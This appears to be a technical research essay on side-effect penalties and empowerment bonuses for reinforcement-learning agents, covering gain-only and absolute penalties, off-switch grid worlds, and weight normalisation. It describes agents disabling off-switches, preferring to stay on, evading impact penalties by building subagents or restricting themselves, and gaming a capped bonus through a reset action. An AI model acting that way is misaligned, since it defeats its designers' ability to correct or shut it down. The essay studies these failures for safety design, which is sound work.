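If the robot steps back and forth forever, the discounted total at γ = 0.99 is 99λ for the absolute penalty and about half that for either of the other two. None of the three ever adds to the agent's reward, whereas the signed penalty does so for losses.

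On its own, a gain-only penalty lets an agent gradually lose abilities. The agent is not penalised for losing an ability but is penalised each time it regains one, so a robot that lends out a tool is penalised when it takes the tool back. A decrease-only penalty has the opposite tendency, because it penalises the agent for losing abilities but not for gaining them.

### The off-switch and the 2019 ablation

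Turner and colleagues tested the choice between absolute and decrease-only penalties in 2019, in an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a design at a time. They used five small grid worlds:

- **Options:** the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate irreversibly into a corner.
- **Damage:** the shortest route bumps into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- **Correction:** the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch.
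- **Offset:** the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt, and should not put it back afterwards.
- **Interference:** a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should not block it.

The agent received 1 for completing the task. The researchers deducted 2 from its score for the side effect, but the agent never saw this deduction. They drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random for each trial, though five were enough.

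| Version | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full penalty (absolute, with rollouts) | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| One-step comparison | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Decrease-only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Comparison with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Comparison with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
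| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach, also penalises only decreases, and it failed Correction for the same reason. An agent that disables the switch stays on, so its auxiliary Q-values are higher than if it had done nothing and been shut down, and a decrease-only penalty does not apply to that increase.

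The researchers penalised absolute change because they wanted an agent that accepts shutdown but has no reason to shut itself down. They admitted that penalising gains looks odd at first, since nobody minds if an agent becomes better at the right goal. But the designers must also be able to correct the agent, and an agent that hides in the factory to escape shutdown has made itself more able. Turner later described penalising decreases as a way to limit side effects, and penalising increases as a way to keep the agent from taking power away from its designers.

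Krakovna and her co-authors found the same pattern in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* when the penalty compared the current state with what would have happened had the agent never acted. Agents disabled the switch under the decrease-only versions of both relative reachability and the attainable-utility penalty, and left it alone under the absolute versions. The pattern did not hold in another grid world, where an interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. Their results differ from Turner's in that agents left the switch alone under every penalty that used the starting state for comparison. The researchers thought this was probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. They also warned that penalising gains can interfere with changes people want an agent to make.

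Neither experiment included a gain-only penalty. By the definitions, it would penalise disabling the switch as much as the absolute penalty does. It would do much worse in Options, because pushing the crate into the corner gives the agent almost nothing it could not have had a step later. The penalty would therefore be tiny, and the agent would have no reason to take the longer route.

### Turner's 2020 proposal

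In 2020 Turner nevertheless argued for penalising very capable agents only for gains. The argument rests on a conjecture that badly specified goals lead to catastrophe mainly because pursuing them gives an agent reasons to gain power. If that is right, an agent that does not gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe, and losses matter much less.

Turner also worried that a clever agent could gain power without changing its auxiliary Q-values. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is for staying switched on. The agent could build a machine that watches its behaviour and restrains it whenever it pursues that reward. Its measured ability to stay on would remain the same, however much power it gained for its real task. Turner responded by dropping the auxiliary functions and measuring the agent's ability to pursue its own task reward, R. The agent gains power to do better at R, so getting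 that benefit also raises its measured ability.

The resulting penalty is

λ · max(E[V_R(s′)] − E[V_R(s₀)], 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s,no-op))

Here V_R is the attainable utility for the agent's own task, E is an average over possible outcomes, s′ is the state after acting and s₀ is the state after doing nothing. The numerator leaves out immediate reward, so the agent can collect it without being penalised. The denominator is what the agent would lose by idling for one step. If it is zero, doing nothing is already optimal, so the agent does nothing.

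Penalising losses makes little sense in this version, because the agent already has an incentive to keep its ability to pursue R, and cautious behaviour often reduces that ability. For example, using up a one-off supply of reward leaves less to collect later, so the absolute penalty would apply.

Turner tried the formula in Correction. The earlier one-step agent disabled its off-switch at any λ up to 1, while the new agent did so only up to 0.125. The earlier agent's only substantial penalty came from reaching the goal, which ended the episode and reduced all its auxiliary Q-values to zero. The new agent was penalised for following the best route to the goal. When reward depends only on the state, the penalty for the best available action under this formula is λ/γ, which is almost exactly λ, so a threshold of one eighth would fit a route with eight penalised steps.

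The lower threshold is an improvement, since a designer can get the agent to accept shutdown at a much smaller λ. But it is weak evidence about the effect of penalising only gains, because the formula also changed the auxiliary reward, the treatment of immediate reward and the denominator, and any of these could explain the eightfold difference. The new denominator alone has a drastic effect, since fetching a cup and seizing a power station would each receive a penalty of about λ if each were the best move available at the time.

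Krakovna objected that testing in a single grid world was far too little, and that this version cannot prevent side effects even in principle. Her example was an AI system that designs viruses in a laboratory. The penalty would penalise the system for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its task, but not for letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, if the pandemic brought no gain in attainable reward. Turner agreed that the formula was unsuitable for problems like SafeLife, where ordinary breakage is the main concern, and defended it only for agents capable enough that power-seeking is the greater danger.

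### Gains an optimal agent has already counted

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a deeper problem with Turner's explanation of impact as a change in what an agent believes it can achieve. An optimal agent in a deterministic world knows from the start everything its plan will achieve, so those beliefs never change as it carries out the plan. In a random world they can change, but the average change is zero. An agent that plans to acquire a fortune already counts the fortune in its attainable utility, so by this definition it gains no power on the day the money arrives.

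Turner replied that this affects the formal definition more than the idea behind it. In the ordinary sense, power concerns opportunities that someone of roughly human ability could notice and use, so a fortune is a gain even if the agent foresaw it. Turner compared the idea to telling a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips this month without expanding the factory's capacity. Shah was unsure whether repairing a machine or finding steel with fewer defects would count as expansion. After they continued the discussion in private, Turner wrote that the concept was sound, but that this was only a mild reason to expect working versions for superintelligent agents.

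Auxiliary reward functions partly avoid the difficulty. An agent does not follow the optimal policy for any of them, so its attainable utility for an auxiliary goal rises and falls as it works on something else. The difficulty remains for gains that will still be available later, as with the door that never locks.

Shah also calculated that, under the 2020 penalty, an agent following the optimal policy for its task is penalised by about λ at every step, whether or not it is gaining power. Shah did not discount later penalties, so the total was infinite. With discounting at γ = 0.996, the total is 251λ, against at most 250 in task reward if the reward never exceeds 1 per step. If λ is around 1 or more, an agent that can idle without penalty will not follow the optimal policy indefinitely. With a constant denominator and a world that changes only when the agent acts, Shah found a penalty proportional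 to (1−γ)V_R in every state, the same steady penalty as in the signed version above. Shah thought both versions were more like telling an agent to settle for a mediocre result than like limiting its power.

### Adding the bonus

Penalising only gains becomes more attractive when the reward includes an empowerment bonus, because the bonus discourages losses, which Turner's formula left to the task reward. In the example of the door that is about to lock, let γ be 0.99 and λ be 4β. The room beyond the door is worth 1 bit of empowerment, or 99β in discounted bonus. Suppose also that an agent already in the room can leave through a door that locks permanently behind it.

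| Terms in the reward | Task reward needed to enter the room | Task reward needed to leave it for good |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus alone | none | 99β |
| Gain-only penalty alone | 198β | none |
| Bonus and gain-only penalty | 99β | 99β |
| Bonus and absolute penalty | 99β | 297β |

With both the bonus and the gain-only penalty, the agent stays on whichever side it starts unless the task reward for crossing exceeds 99β. For this door, the two barriers are equal when λ is 4β, and any λ above 2β keeps a barrier on both sides.

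The absolute penalty also keeps the agent in place, but it penalises the loss on top of the lost bonus. The task reward needed to justify leaving the room is therefore three times that needed to justify entering it. The agent would be reluctant to hand over equipment, close accounts or finish with a workspace, even when the designer wanted it to. Under the gain-only penalty, the designer can use β to set how much a loss reduces the reward, and then choose λ for gains.

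The balance depends on the agent having to take the gain now or lose it. If the door never locks, the agent enters unless λ exceeds 200β, and once inside it has a reason to stay. Repeated often enough, this becomes a ratchet in the bonus's favour, because the agent incurs almost no penalty for taking each lasting opportunity and would lose some of the bonus by giving one up. An absolute penalty would strengthen the ratchet, because it would also penalise giving opportunities up.

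### Losses that leave the bonus unchanged

An agent can lose some options and gain others without a change in its empowerment. Krakovna and her co-authors give the example of an agent that takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place. The agent may have as many options as before, so a measure based on empowerment registers no loss when the vase is destroyed. An absolute or decrease-only penalty registers the loss whenever some auxiliary reward function depends on the vase. If only gains are penalised, neither the empowerment bonus nor the penalty registers it.

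Distance is a more common problem. A robot with a three-step empowerment horizon gets credit for being able to break or spare a vase only while it is within three steps of it. Suppose the robot knocks the vase over in passing and is out of range three steps later. It loses at most 1 bit on each of those steps, for a total of at most 2.9β at γ = 0.99. After that, its empowerment is the same as if the vase were intact. Under the absolute penalty, the same accident adds a penalty of 99λ, because the vase's future reward is lost wherever the robot goes next.

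A longer empowerment horizon would increase the reward lost in the accident, up to 99β if the vase stayed within reach forever. But the short horizon kept the bonus from directly rewarding distant gains. A designer who stops penalising losses therefore has to lengthen the horizon and give up some of the separation between the bonus and the penalty.

Penalising only gains can leave people less protected than vases. In Damage, the person paces predictably, and an agent that bumps into them loses the choice of whether to do so. If the person instead wandered about and sometimes blocked the agent's way, they would make the results of its actions less certain, which lowers empowerment. Removing them could then increase the bonus, while the penalty would apply only to the slightly easier movement. The agent would not be penalised for harming the person, though that loss ought to count. This is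 a strong reason to keep some penalty for losses, at least for auxiliary reward functions that concern people or things the designer knows to be fragile.

### Shutdown

A switched-off agent can choose nothing, so it has no empowerment. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) treats self-preservation as a special case of seeking power for this reason. The usual argument that agents will resist shutdown is that staying on helps with almost any goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a gap in that argument. An agent may have many goals, and even if staying on helps with one of them, we can't conclude that it helps with the whole set without knowing the other goals and how much weight each one has.

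An empowerment bonus adds a goal that shutdown always defeats, with a known weight of β per bit. Hayashi and Takahashi note that when two options have the same short-term reward, an agent that cares only about outside reward may be indifferent, but one that also seeks empowerment will choose the option with more control. By the same reasoning, an agent with the bonus would still prefer to stay on after finishing its task.

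*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how this can go wrong even when the designer wants the agent to shut down. Moving towards the switch helps the agent reach that goal, but if it also receives reward for being in a useful position, it can get more reward by staying near the switch indefinitely than by shutting down. The empowerment bonus has the same structure, since the agent receives it at every step for its position until it shuts down.

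In the off-switch example, suppose γ is 0.996 and the agent has 2 bits of empowerment while it is on. Staying on forever is then worth 2β·0.996/(1−0.996) = 498β. One auxiliary reward function gives 1 per step for being on. The agent will leave the switch alone only if the penalty outweighs the bonus.

| Penalty | Charge for disabling the switch | λ needed to outweigh the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease-only | 0 | no value is enough |
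| Gain-only or absolute, one-step comparison | λ | about 500β |
| Gain-only or absolute, full comparison with shutdown | 250λ | about 2β |

A λ of 500β would make the agent useless, since an ordinary step towards an auxiliary goal would be penalised nearly as much as disabling the switch. A λ of 2β is workable. The agent also gives up its future task reward when it shuts down, so if that reward is T, λ has to exceed 2β + T/250. For a single goal with a reward of 1, T/250 is only 0.004, but for a task that gives a reward of 1 at every step, it is about 1.

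The auxiliary reward never exceeds 1 per step, so the penalty for avoiding shutdown cannot exceed 250λ, but empowerment has no such limit. Under the full comparison, the required λ is roughly β times the agent's empowerment in bits, or about 20β for an agent with 20 bits. A λ that makes a weak agent accept shutdown may therefore fail once the agent becomes more capable, which the bonus encourages.

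An agent is still penalised for disabling its off-switch when losses are no longer penalised, because disabling it counts as a gain. The gain-only penalty would not stop the agent from shutting itself down early, but the bonus would, since the agent would lose 500β by doing so. With both terms and a high enough λ, the agent therefore accepts shutdown and has no reason to bring it about, which is what Turner and his co-authors asked for in 2019.

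Suppose a robot's battery will run flat unless it plugs itself in. Doing nothing leaves the robot inactive, while plugging in keeps it active, so under a full comparison the penalty for plugging in is again 250λ. If the task stakes are the same, any λ large enough to stop the robot from disabling its off-switch also stops it from recharging. The designer would have to arrange for someone else to recharge it, or build recharging into the default behaviour that serves as the no-op.

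Other proposals avoid making shutdown depend on a ratio of weights. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks four safety terms strictly above the task, including one that preserves people's access to the off-switch and one that concerns caution about irreversible effects. The agent pursues its task only among the actions that do best on all four, so no amount of task reward can outweigh people's access to the switch. An empowerment bonus placed with the task, below those terms, could not outweigh it either. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* considers an agent that seeks its own shutdown, in a setting where any dangerous capability would also let it reach the switch. Such an agent might still gather power to get there, so the capability has to lead to shutdown quickly. An empowerment bonus would work directly against this design.

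### Agents that restrict themselves

The most persistent objection to the penalty came from Stuart Armstrong, in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). The penalty measures what the agent itself could do, so an agent can avoid it by building a second machine, a subagent, to do the work.

Armstrong's example is a grid world with a robot, a blue button that gives the task reward and a red button that gives the auxiliary reward. The robot can assemble a subagent from three nearby parts. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then act freely. Throughout the construction, the robot's quickest way to the red button is still to walk there itself, so its attainable utility does not change and it incurs no penalty. Once the subagent is running, the robot does nothing forever, and an agent that does nothing is never penalised, whatever the subagent does.

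Longer rollouts don't necessarily help. If the rollouts use a default behaviour that differs from what the robot actually does, the robot can program the subagent to be harmless while the robot follows the default and to act freely once the robot departs from it. If the default and the actual behaviour are both inaction, the subagent cannot tell the two cases apart. The comparison is then, in effect, with a world in which the robot did nothing from the time it built the subagent.

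In that setting, a subagent lets an agent become stronger than the absolute penalty allows, but not weaker. Penalising only gains therefore keeps the part of the penalty that is easy to evade and removes the penalty for losses, which is much harder to evade. The robot can evade the penalty for gains if it gives up control of the subagent. If it could order the subagent to press the red button, that ability would count as its own. When Armstrong's robot has to give its own legs to the subagent, it can no longer reach the red button, and it is penalised for that loss unless the subagent still obeys it.

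Turner had hoped that measuring the agent's own task reward, R, would close the loophole, since a powerful subagent that pursued R would raise the agent's attainable utility for R. Armstrong showed that the robot could also get around this by programming the subagent so that finishing it one turn late does not reduce the expected reward. If the subagent is ready on time, it holds the robot back for a turn before pursuing R, and if it is a turn late, it pursues R immediately. Building and pausing therefore lead to the same expected reward at every turn, so there is no gain to penalise.

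Turner largely accepted that an agent can undermine the penalty by restricting its own future actions. The problem had survived every other improvement, and Turner took this as some evidence that it was hard, but not strong evidence, because earlier problems that had looked fatal had turned out to be fixable. Armstrong drew the opposite lesson from the same history, in which one impact measure after another had failed.

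### Would the bonus discourage it?

The bonus shrinks when an agent loses options, so it discourages the agent from restricting itself, but only when the restriction is severe and lasts a long time.

Armstrong notes that an agent can restrict itself without any subagent, such as by blocking its own ability to turn. It can then walk past the red button without being able to reach it. On the open floor of the maze, a robot has 5.93 bits of empowerment at a horizon of five steps, but only 2.58 bits if it can only go forward or wait. At γ = 0.99, losing the difference permanently reduces the robot's discounted bonus by 331β, while losing it for eight steps reduces the bonus by at most 26β. Suppose the restriction lets the robot avoid a penalty of 49.5λ, which is 198β at λ = 4β. The robot would not restrict itself permanently to avoid that penalty, but it would fit a lock that opens by itself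 after eight steps. A gain-only penalty would not penalise fitting the lock, whereas an absolute penalty might, because fitting it reduces attainable utility.

The bonus is even less effective against a subagent. In Armstrong's grid world, the robot keeps all its abilities and chooses not to use them, so it loses no bonus by doing nothing forever, as long as the subagent doesn't obstruct it.

If the subagent takes orders, the bonus encourages the robot to build it. A subagent that responds to eight different commands with eight different results can add up to 3 bits to the robot's empowerment, worth 297β at γ = 0.99, even if the robot never gives a command. The gain-only penalty would apply to this ability only where an auxiliary reward function depends on the results. The robot could therefore collect the bonus by building a subagent that obeys it in matters no auxiliary function measures,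 such as the settings of some lights, and avoid the penalty by having the subagent pursue the task independently in everything else.

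## How should the two terms be weighted and normalised?

If the penalty weight λ is too large, the agent stops doing its task. Because this limits λ, the designer has to keep the bonus weight β small, or the agent will collect options in spite of the penalty. How small β must be depends on the normaliser, the quantity that divides the change in auxiliary Q-values. The designer can also adjust λ over time, limit the total gain in attainable utility, or cap the bonus.

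### Why the auxiliary Q-values need a normaliser

An auxiliary reward function has no natural unit. If a designer multiplies it by ten, its optimal policy stays the same, but the auxiliary Q-values and the penalty become ten times larger. The scale of the task reward is also arbitrary. Turner and colleagues proved in 2019 that a designer who multiplies the task reward by a constant must multiply λ by the same constant to preserve the agent's behaviour. If the reward includes an empowerment bonus, the designer must also multiply β by that constant.

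In an experiment in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), an agent maximises entropy, a measure of how varied its exploration is, and incurs a cost for entering holes. When the researchers lowered this cost, they needed a larger penalty weight to get similar results.

The SafeLife experiments used no normaliser, and Turner and colleagues noted in 2020 that auxiliary reward was not comparable across trials. The same λ may therefore have produced a stronger penalty in one trial than in another.

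### Three ways to scale the penalty

Without a normaliser, the penalty is simply λ·D(s,a). In the 2019 grid worlds, Turner and his co-authors instead divided the total change by the total attainable utility after doing nothing:

λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,no-op)| / Σ_i Q_i(s,no-op)

This is a relative change, so the unit of the auxiliary rewards cancels. Turner's 2020 formula divides by V(s) − Q(s,no-op), the value the agent would lose by idling for one step.

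In the earlier door example, the door adds 1 bit of empowerment, worth 99β at γ = 0.99, and raises the auxiliary reward from 0.5 to 1 per step. If the door is about to lock, walking through changes attainable utility by 49.5. Dividing by the no-op's value of 50 gives a relative change of 0.99, so λ must exceed 100β to keep the agent out, compared with 2β without normalisation. If the door never locks, the change is 0.495 and the no-op's value is 99. The relative change is only 0.005, so λ must exceed about 20,000β, compared with 200β without normalisation.

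Turner's 2020 formula uses the agent's task reward, but the same denominator can be applied to this auxiliary reward. Idling for one step loses the agent 49.5 at the door about to lock and 0.495 at the door that never locks. At both doors, the gain from walking through is about 1.01 times that loss, so the penalty is 1.01λ and λ has to exceed 98β. The penalty no longer depends on whether the opportunity will last, but, as with the cup and the power station, it also hardly depends on the size of the gain.

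### As the agent grows more able

Turner chose the 2020 denominator with increasingly capable agents in mind. An agent might go from 50 to 90 per cent of the highest possible attainable utility by being useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. Going from 90 to 99 per cent, Turner argued, probably involves taking power away from people. The penalty should therefore not shrink as the agent approaches the maximum.

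Suppose both gains are now-or-never opportunities, and the maximum is 100. Without a normaliser, the first has a penalty of about 40λ and the second about 9λ. Dividing by the no-op's value gives 0.79λ and 0.10λ, which makes the later gain's penalty even smaller relative to the first's. Dividing by the disadvantage of inaction gives 1.01λ for both.

Dividing by the no-op's value helps if the designer uses one auxiliary reward function per cell, because attainable utility then doubles whenever the number of reachable cells doubles. Every now-or-never doubling has a penalty of about λ and adds 1 bit of empowerment, so a λ of about 100β balances all of them. But if each auxiliary reward function gives every cell a random reward between 0 and 1, attainable utility levels off, and the normaliser makes the mismatch worse. The λ needed rises about thirteenfold, from about 500β for going from 2 cells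 to 4 to about 6,500β for going from 32 to 64. Without the normaliser, it rises ninefold.

The no-op's value also depends on an arbitrary constant. Adding 1 per step to the auxiliary reward on both sides of the door leaves the agent's preferences between them unchanged, but it adds 100 to the no-op's value. The relative change at the door about to lock therefore falls from 0.99 to 0.33, and the λ needed triples to 300β. In 2019, Turner and his co-authors suggested dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead. The added constant then cancels, and λ becomes the amount subtracted from the reward for one mild action. If that action changes attainable utility by 0.99, the thresholds are close to the original 2β and 200β. The designer has to pick an action that stays mild in every state.

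### The upper limit on λ

In most of the 2019 grid worlds, reaching the goal earned the agent 1 but reduced all its attainable utilities to zero. The relative change was therefore 1 and the combined reward for finishing was 1 − λ, so agents with λ above 1 never finished. The researchers used a default λ of 0.67 and found that small values let side effects return in the grid world with the crate.

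In SafeLife, the largest workable penalty weight was lower, though the units were different. The researchers raised λ steadily during training from 0.001 to a final value of 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5. At 0.1, the agent earned 98 per cent of the reward and caused just over half the side effects of an agent without the penalty. At 0.5 it was more cautious, and above 0.5 it stopped moving.

| Normaliser | λ needed, door about to lock | λ needed, door that never locks | Highest λ at which the agent still did its task | Largest β for each door |
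|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2β | 200β | 0.5 (SafeLife, 2020) | depends on the auxiliary unit |
| No-op's total attainable utility | 100β | 20,000β | 1 (grid worlds, 2019) | 0.01 and 0.00005 |
| Disadvantage of inaction | 98β | 98β | 0.125 (one grid world, 2020) | 0.0013 for both |

At a β of 0.00005, one bit of empowerment held forever adds 0.005 to the return, or half a per cent of the task reward. Such a weak bonus would do little to guide an agent towards a distant goal. The agent collects the bonus for less time in a 20-step episode, so β could be about six times larger.

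Finishing the task also ends the bonus. An agent that could idle forever with 2 bits of empowerment would give up 198β by finishing, so it finishes only if 1 − λ is greater than 198β. If λ is 100β, β has to be below about 0.0034, a third of the limit in the table.

These sweeps are six or seven years old and used small agents, so the values of 0.5 and 0.125 may be specific to those agents and tasks. Because the limit of 1 follows from the formula, it would also apply to a more capable agent in any task worth 1 that ends with the loss of all attainable utility.

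### How much weight for empowerment?

Leibfried and colleagues multiplied task reward by 10 and empowerment by 0.1, which made a unit of empowerment worth a hundredth of a unit of task reward. They chose these weights in trial runs on two simulated robots and then used them for all the others. In the version that added empowerment as a separate bonus, they clipped the bonus to between -20 and 20 before weighting it, so it could change the reward by at most 2 per step, equivalent to 0.2 units of unweighted task reward.

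Even at this low weight, the results were mixed. Both methods improved early learning on three pendulum tasks. One also helped early on with a four-legged robot, and the other with a hopping robot and a humanoid. Neither consistently beat soft actor-critic, the strongest baseline. Leibfried and his co-authors were not surprised, because a task may give high rewards in states with little empowerment. In one of their grid worlds, for example, the goal is in the lower left, but the cells with the most options are in the upper right.

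If β were 0.01 in the door example, the penalty divided by the no-op's value would need a λ of 1 at the door about to lock, which is at the limit for the 2019 tasks. At the door that never locks, it would need a λ of nearly 200, far above that limit. This comparison is rough because the simulated robots received reward continually and the grid-world agents received it only once.

Designers usually fix the weight of an exploration bonus by hand. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the best balance can vary between tasks, stages of training and even states. But the exact value may not always matter. In *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026), halving the weight of an exploration reward slowed a language-model agent's learning and doubling it caused minor instability, but final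 performance was similar. Without the reward, the agent levelled off at a lower score.

That tolerance is unlikely to extend to a permanent empowerment bonus. According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a persistent bonus can bias the agent away from the best policy for its task. The penalty also has to grow with such a bonus. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) demonstrates this with an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for acting randomly and which Leibfried and his co-authors derive as a special case of their own formula. As the researchers raised the weight of the entropy bonus, the bonus eventually overcame any fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour. However, a very large penalty can make learning unstable when a neural network estimates the values.

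### Lowering λ from a high start

Turner and his co-authors suggested in 2019 that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. In 2020 Turner proved a condition under which this is safe. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 and no plan is worth more than 1. Suppose also that a reasonable plan is worth at least 0.3 and has a total impact of at most I, while every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least 10I. The reasonable plan beats doing nothing once λ falls below 0.3/I, but a catastrophic plan can do so only once λ is below 0.1/I. The designer therefore finds the reasonable plan first, provided no single step cuts λ by two thirds or more.

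An empowerment bonus reduces this margin. If a catastrophic plan permanently adds 10 bits, the bonus adds 990β to its value. Even at β = 0.002, the plan is worth up to 2.98 and beats doing nothing once λ falls below 0.298/I, almost the same threshold as for the reasonable plan. A designer who wants to keep the margin has to know roughly how many bits the worst plans would add.

The SafeLife experiments used the opposite schedule, raising λ during training so that the agent first learned the task and then learned to earn the same reward with fewer side effects. Turner and his co-authors warned that too high a λ leaves the agent no time to adapt, so it avoids the penalty by doing nothing. Early damage does not matter in a simulator, so a rising λ suits training there, while a falling λ is better for an agent that acts in the world.

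The designer can put β on a schedule as well. Leibfried and his co-authors considered this the most promising next step for their method. If β falls to zero as λ rises, the bonus helps the agent explore early in training and no longer opposes the penalty at the end. With a gain-only penalty, however, the finished agent would then have only its task reward to discourage losses.

### Adjusting λ from feedback

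A designer can also let λ respond to what the agent does. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use a penalty modelled on the attainable-utility penalty and update its weight after every action:

new λ = λ + η · (loss − target)

The loss measures how harmful the action was on a scale from 0 to 1, the target is the average loss the designer will accept, and η is a step size. With η at 0.1 and a target of 0.05, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so nineteen harmless actions offset one fully harmful action. The method has no normaliser because λ adapts to the penalty's units.

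Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first T actions is at most

target + ((λ_max − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ_max is a weight at which the agent always chooses the default action. Suppose λ_max is 2, which is 200β for a β of 0.01. Starting from zero, the excess over the target is at most 21/T, or about 0.02 after 1,000 actions. Starting from λ_max, it is at most 0.001.

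The proof requires every action other than the default to have some penalty. An agent with an empowerment bonus could violate this condition by gaining access to the panel of light switches, which adds bits of empowerment without changing any auxiliary Q-value. The method also chooses among actions whose scores stay fixed, so a new λ takes effect immediately, whereas an agent trained on the combined reward might have to learn a new policy. Because λ keeps falling until something goes wrong, Overman and Bayati consider the method poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

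### Limiting gains in attainable utility

Another option is to limit gains directly. The agent maximises task reward plus the bonus while keeping its expected total gain in attainable utility below a limit d. The learning algorithm treats λ as a multiplier, raising it when the gain exceeds d and lowering it, but never below zero, when the gain is under d. The designer no longer has to guess the ratio of λ to β, because doubling β makes the algorithm settle on a λ twice as high.

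With d at 10 and no normaliser, an agent that always walked through the door about to lock would exceed the limit, since the gain is 49.5. But the limit applies to an average, so the agent could meet it by walking through about one time in five. A designer who wants the agent never to take such an opportunity has to limit the gain from each action instead. Doors that never lock remain a problem under either limit. Each adds a gain of only 0.495, so the agent could walk through 20 of them before reaching a total of 10. The limit d is in the same arbitrary unit as the auxiliary rewards, so it still needs a normaliser or a reference action.

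Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, used a constraint to adjust the weight of the bonus rather than that of a penalty. They found that exploration bonuses help on hard tasks but distract agents on easy ones, where agents may do worse than with task reward alone. Their method reduces the bonus's weight when exploration is unnecessary and increases it when needed. Applied to empowerment, the method would lower β in tasks where the agent already earns enough reward, which would also lower the λ needed.

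### Capping the bonus

A cap replaces βE_n(s) with β·min(E_n(s), c), so that options beyond c bits add no reward. Without a cap, the λ needed for an agent to accept shutdown grows with its empowerment. With a cap of 4 bits, a λ of about 4β is enough under a full comparison, however many options the agent gains. Below the cap, each extra bit is still worth 99β, so the thresholds for the doors do not change. Above the cap, the bonus no longer discourages losing options, so an agent with 10 bits could lose 6 of them without losing any reward.

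Some empowerment estimators have a built-in maximum. Garg and colleagues measure empowerment with a fixed number of skills, K, and the choice among K skills can convey at most log₂ K bits. They note that in a deterministic world, the value reaches γ·log₂ K as soon as no two skills lead through the same states, even if their paths are very close together. With 16 skills and γ at 0.99, that is 3.96 bits. They add noise to the agent's actions so that the measure also reflects how far apart the resulting futures are.

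A designer can instead cap the total bonus over an episode. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, studied such a bonus, though not one based on empowerment. The agent has internal needs, such as seeing new views and picking up objects, and receives a reward when a need falls. Because the bonus depends on changes in these needs, most of it cancels over an episode, and the version selected by an automated search could never add more than 0.64 per episode. It improved learning on a task not used in the search, although only 4 of 20 runs solved that task.

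Metoyer then gave the agent a free action that reset all its needs to zero. On a task that requires unlocking a door with a key, the average success rate during training fell from 83 to 14 per cent, below that of agents with no bonus. In an earlier study by Metoyer, a hand-designed bonus of the same type had failed in the same way, even though solving the task was still the best policy under the combined reward. An agent can therefore learn only to collect the bonus even when a cap makes the task worth more.

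## How reliable are estimates of empowerment, and which way do they err?

Most estimates of empowerment are too low, because the usual methods calculate a lower bound. The shortfall tends to be largest where the agent has the most options or the least practice. Other errors make the estimate too high, and it can then be many bits for an agent that controls nothing useful. Both kinds of error change the bonus, so a penalty weight λ that balances true empowerment may not balance the estimate.

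Empowerment can be computed exactly only in small worlds. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, works through every action sequence and every state. An agent with five actions has 3,125 possible five-step sequences, but about 95 trillion twenty-step sequences.

### Predicting the actions from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this enumeration with neural networks. They start by writing mutual information as a drop in uncertainty about the actions:

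I(a; s′ | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s′, s)

Here a is a sequence of n actions, s′ is the state that follows it, and H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about a before s′ is known. The agent can calculate this term because it sets the probabilities of the actions itself. The second term is the uncertainty about a that remains once s′ is known. It depends on the true posterior p(a | s′, s), the probability that the agent took the actions a, given that it started in s and ended in s′. To calculate this posterior, the agent would have to know how the world responds to every sequence.

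The method instead trains a network, the decoder, to predict the actions from the start and end states. Write its prediction as q(a | s′, s). Since log p = log q + log(p/q), averaging over the agent's actions and their outcomes gives

H(a | s′, s) = −E[log₂ q(a | s′, s)] − E[KL(p ‖ q)]

where E is an average and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the decoder's prediction. Putting this into the first equation gives

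I(a; s′ | s) = H(a | s) + E[log₂ q(a | s′, s)] + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

The agent can estimate the first two terms from experience, but it cannot calculate the third, which is the average divergence between the decoder and the posterior. Leaving out the third term gives the variational bound, which differs from the true value by exactly that divergence. A divergence is never negative, so the bound is never above the true value.

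Suppose a robot chooses equally often among four actions, each leading to a different cell. The true information between action and cell is 2 bits. A decoder that always gives the correct action a probability of 0.9 produces a lower bound of 2 + log₂ 0.9, or 1.85 bits. An untrained decoder that gives each action 0.25 produces a bound of 0. A decoder that always gives the correct action only 0.01 produces a bound of −4.6 bits, although true information can't be negative.

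Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, points out two advantages of this approach: the decoder can learn from real transitions alone, and predicting an action is usually easier than predicting a future state, because few actions fit a given transition.

Mohamed and Rezende alternate between training the decoder on recorded experience and training two other networks. One of these gives higher probability to action sequences that the decoder can identify, and the other estimates the empowerment of each state. This last network only approximates the bound, so its estimates can be too high or too low.

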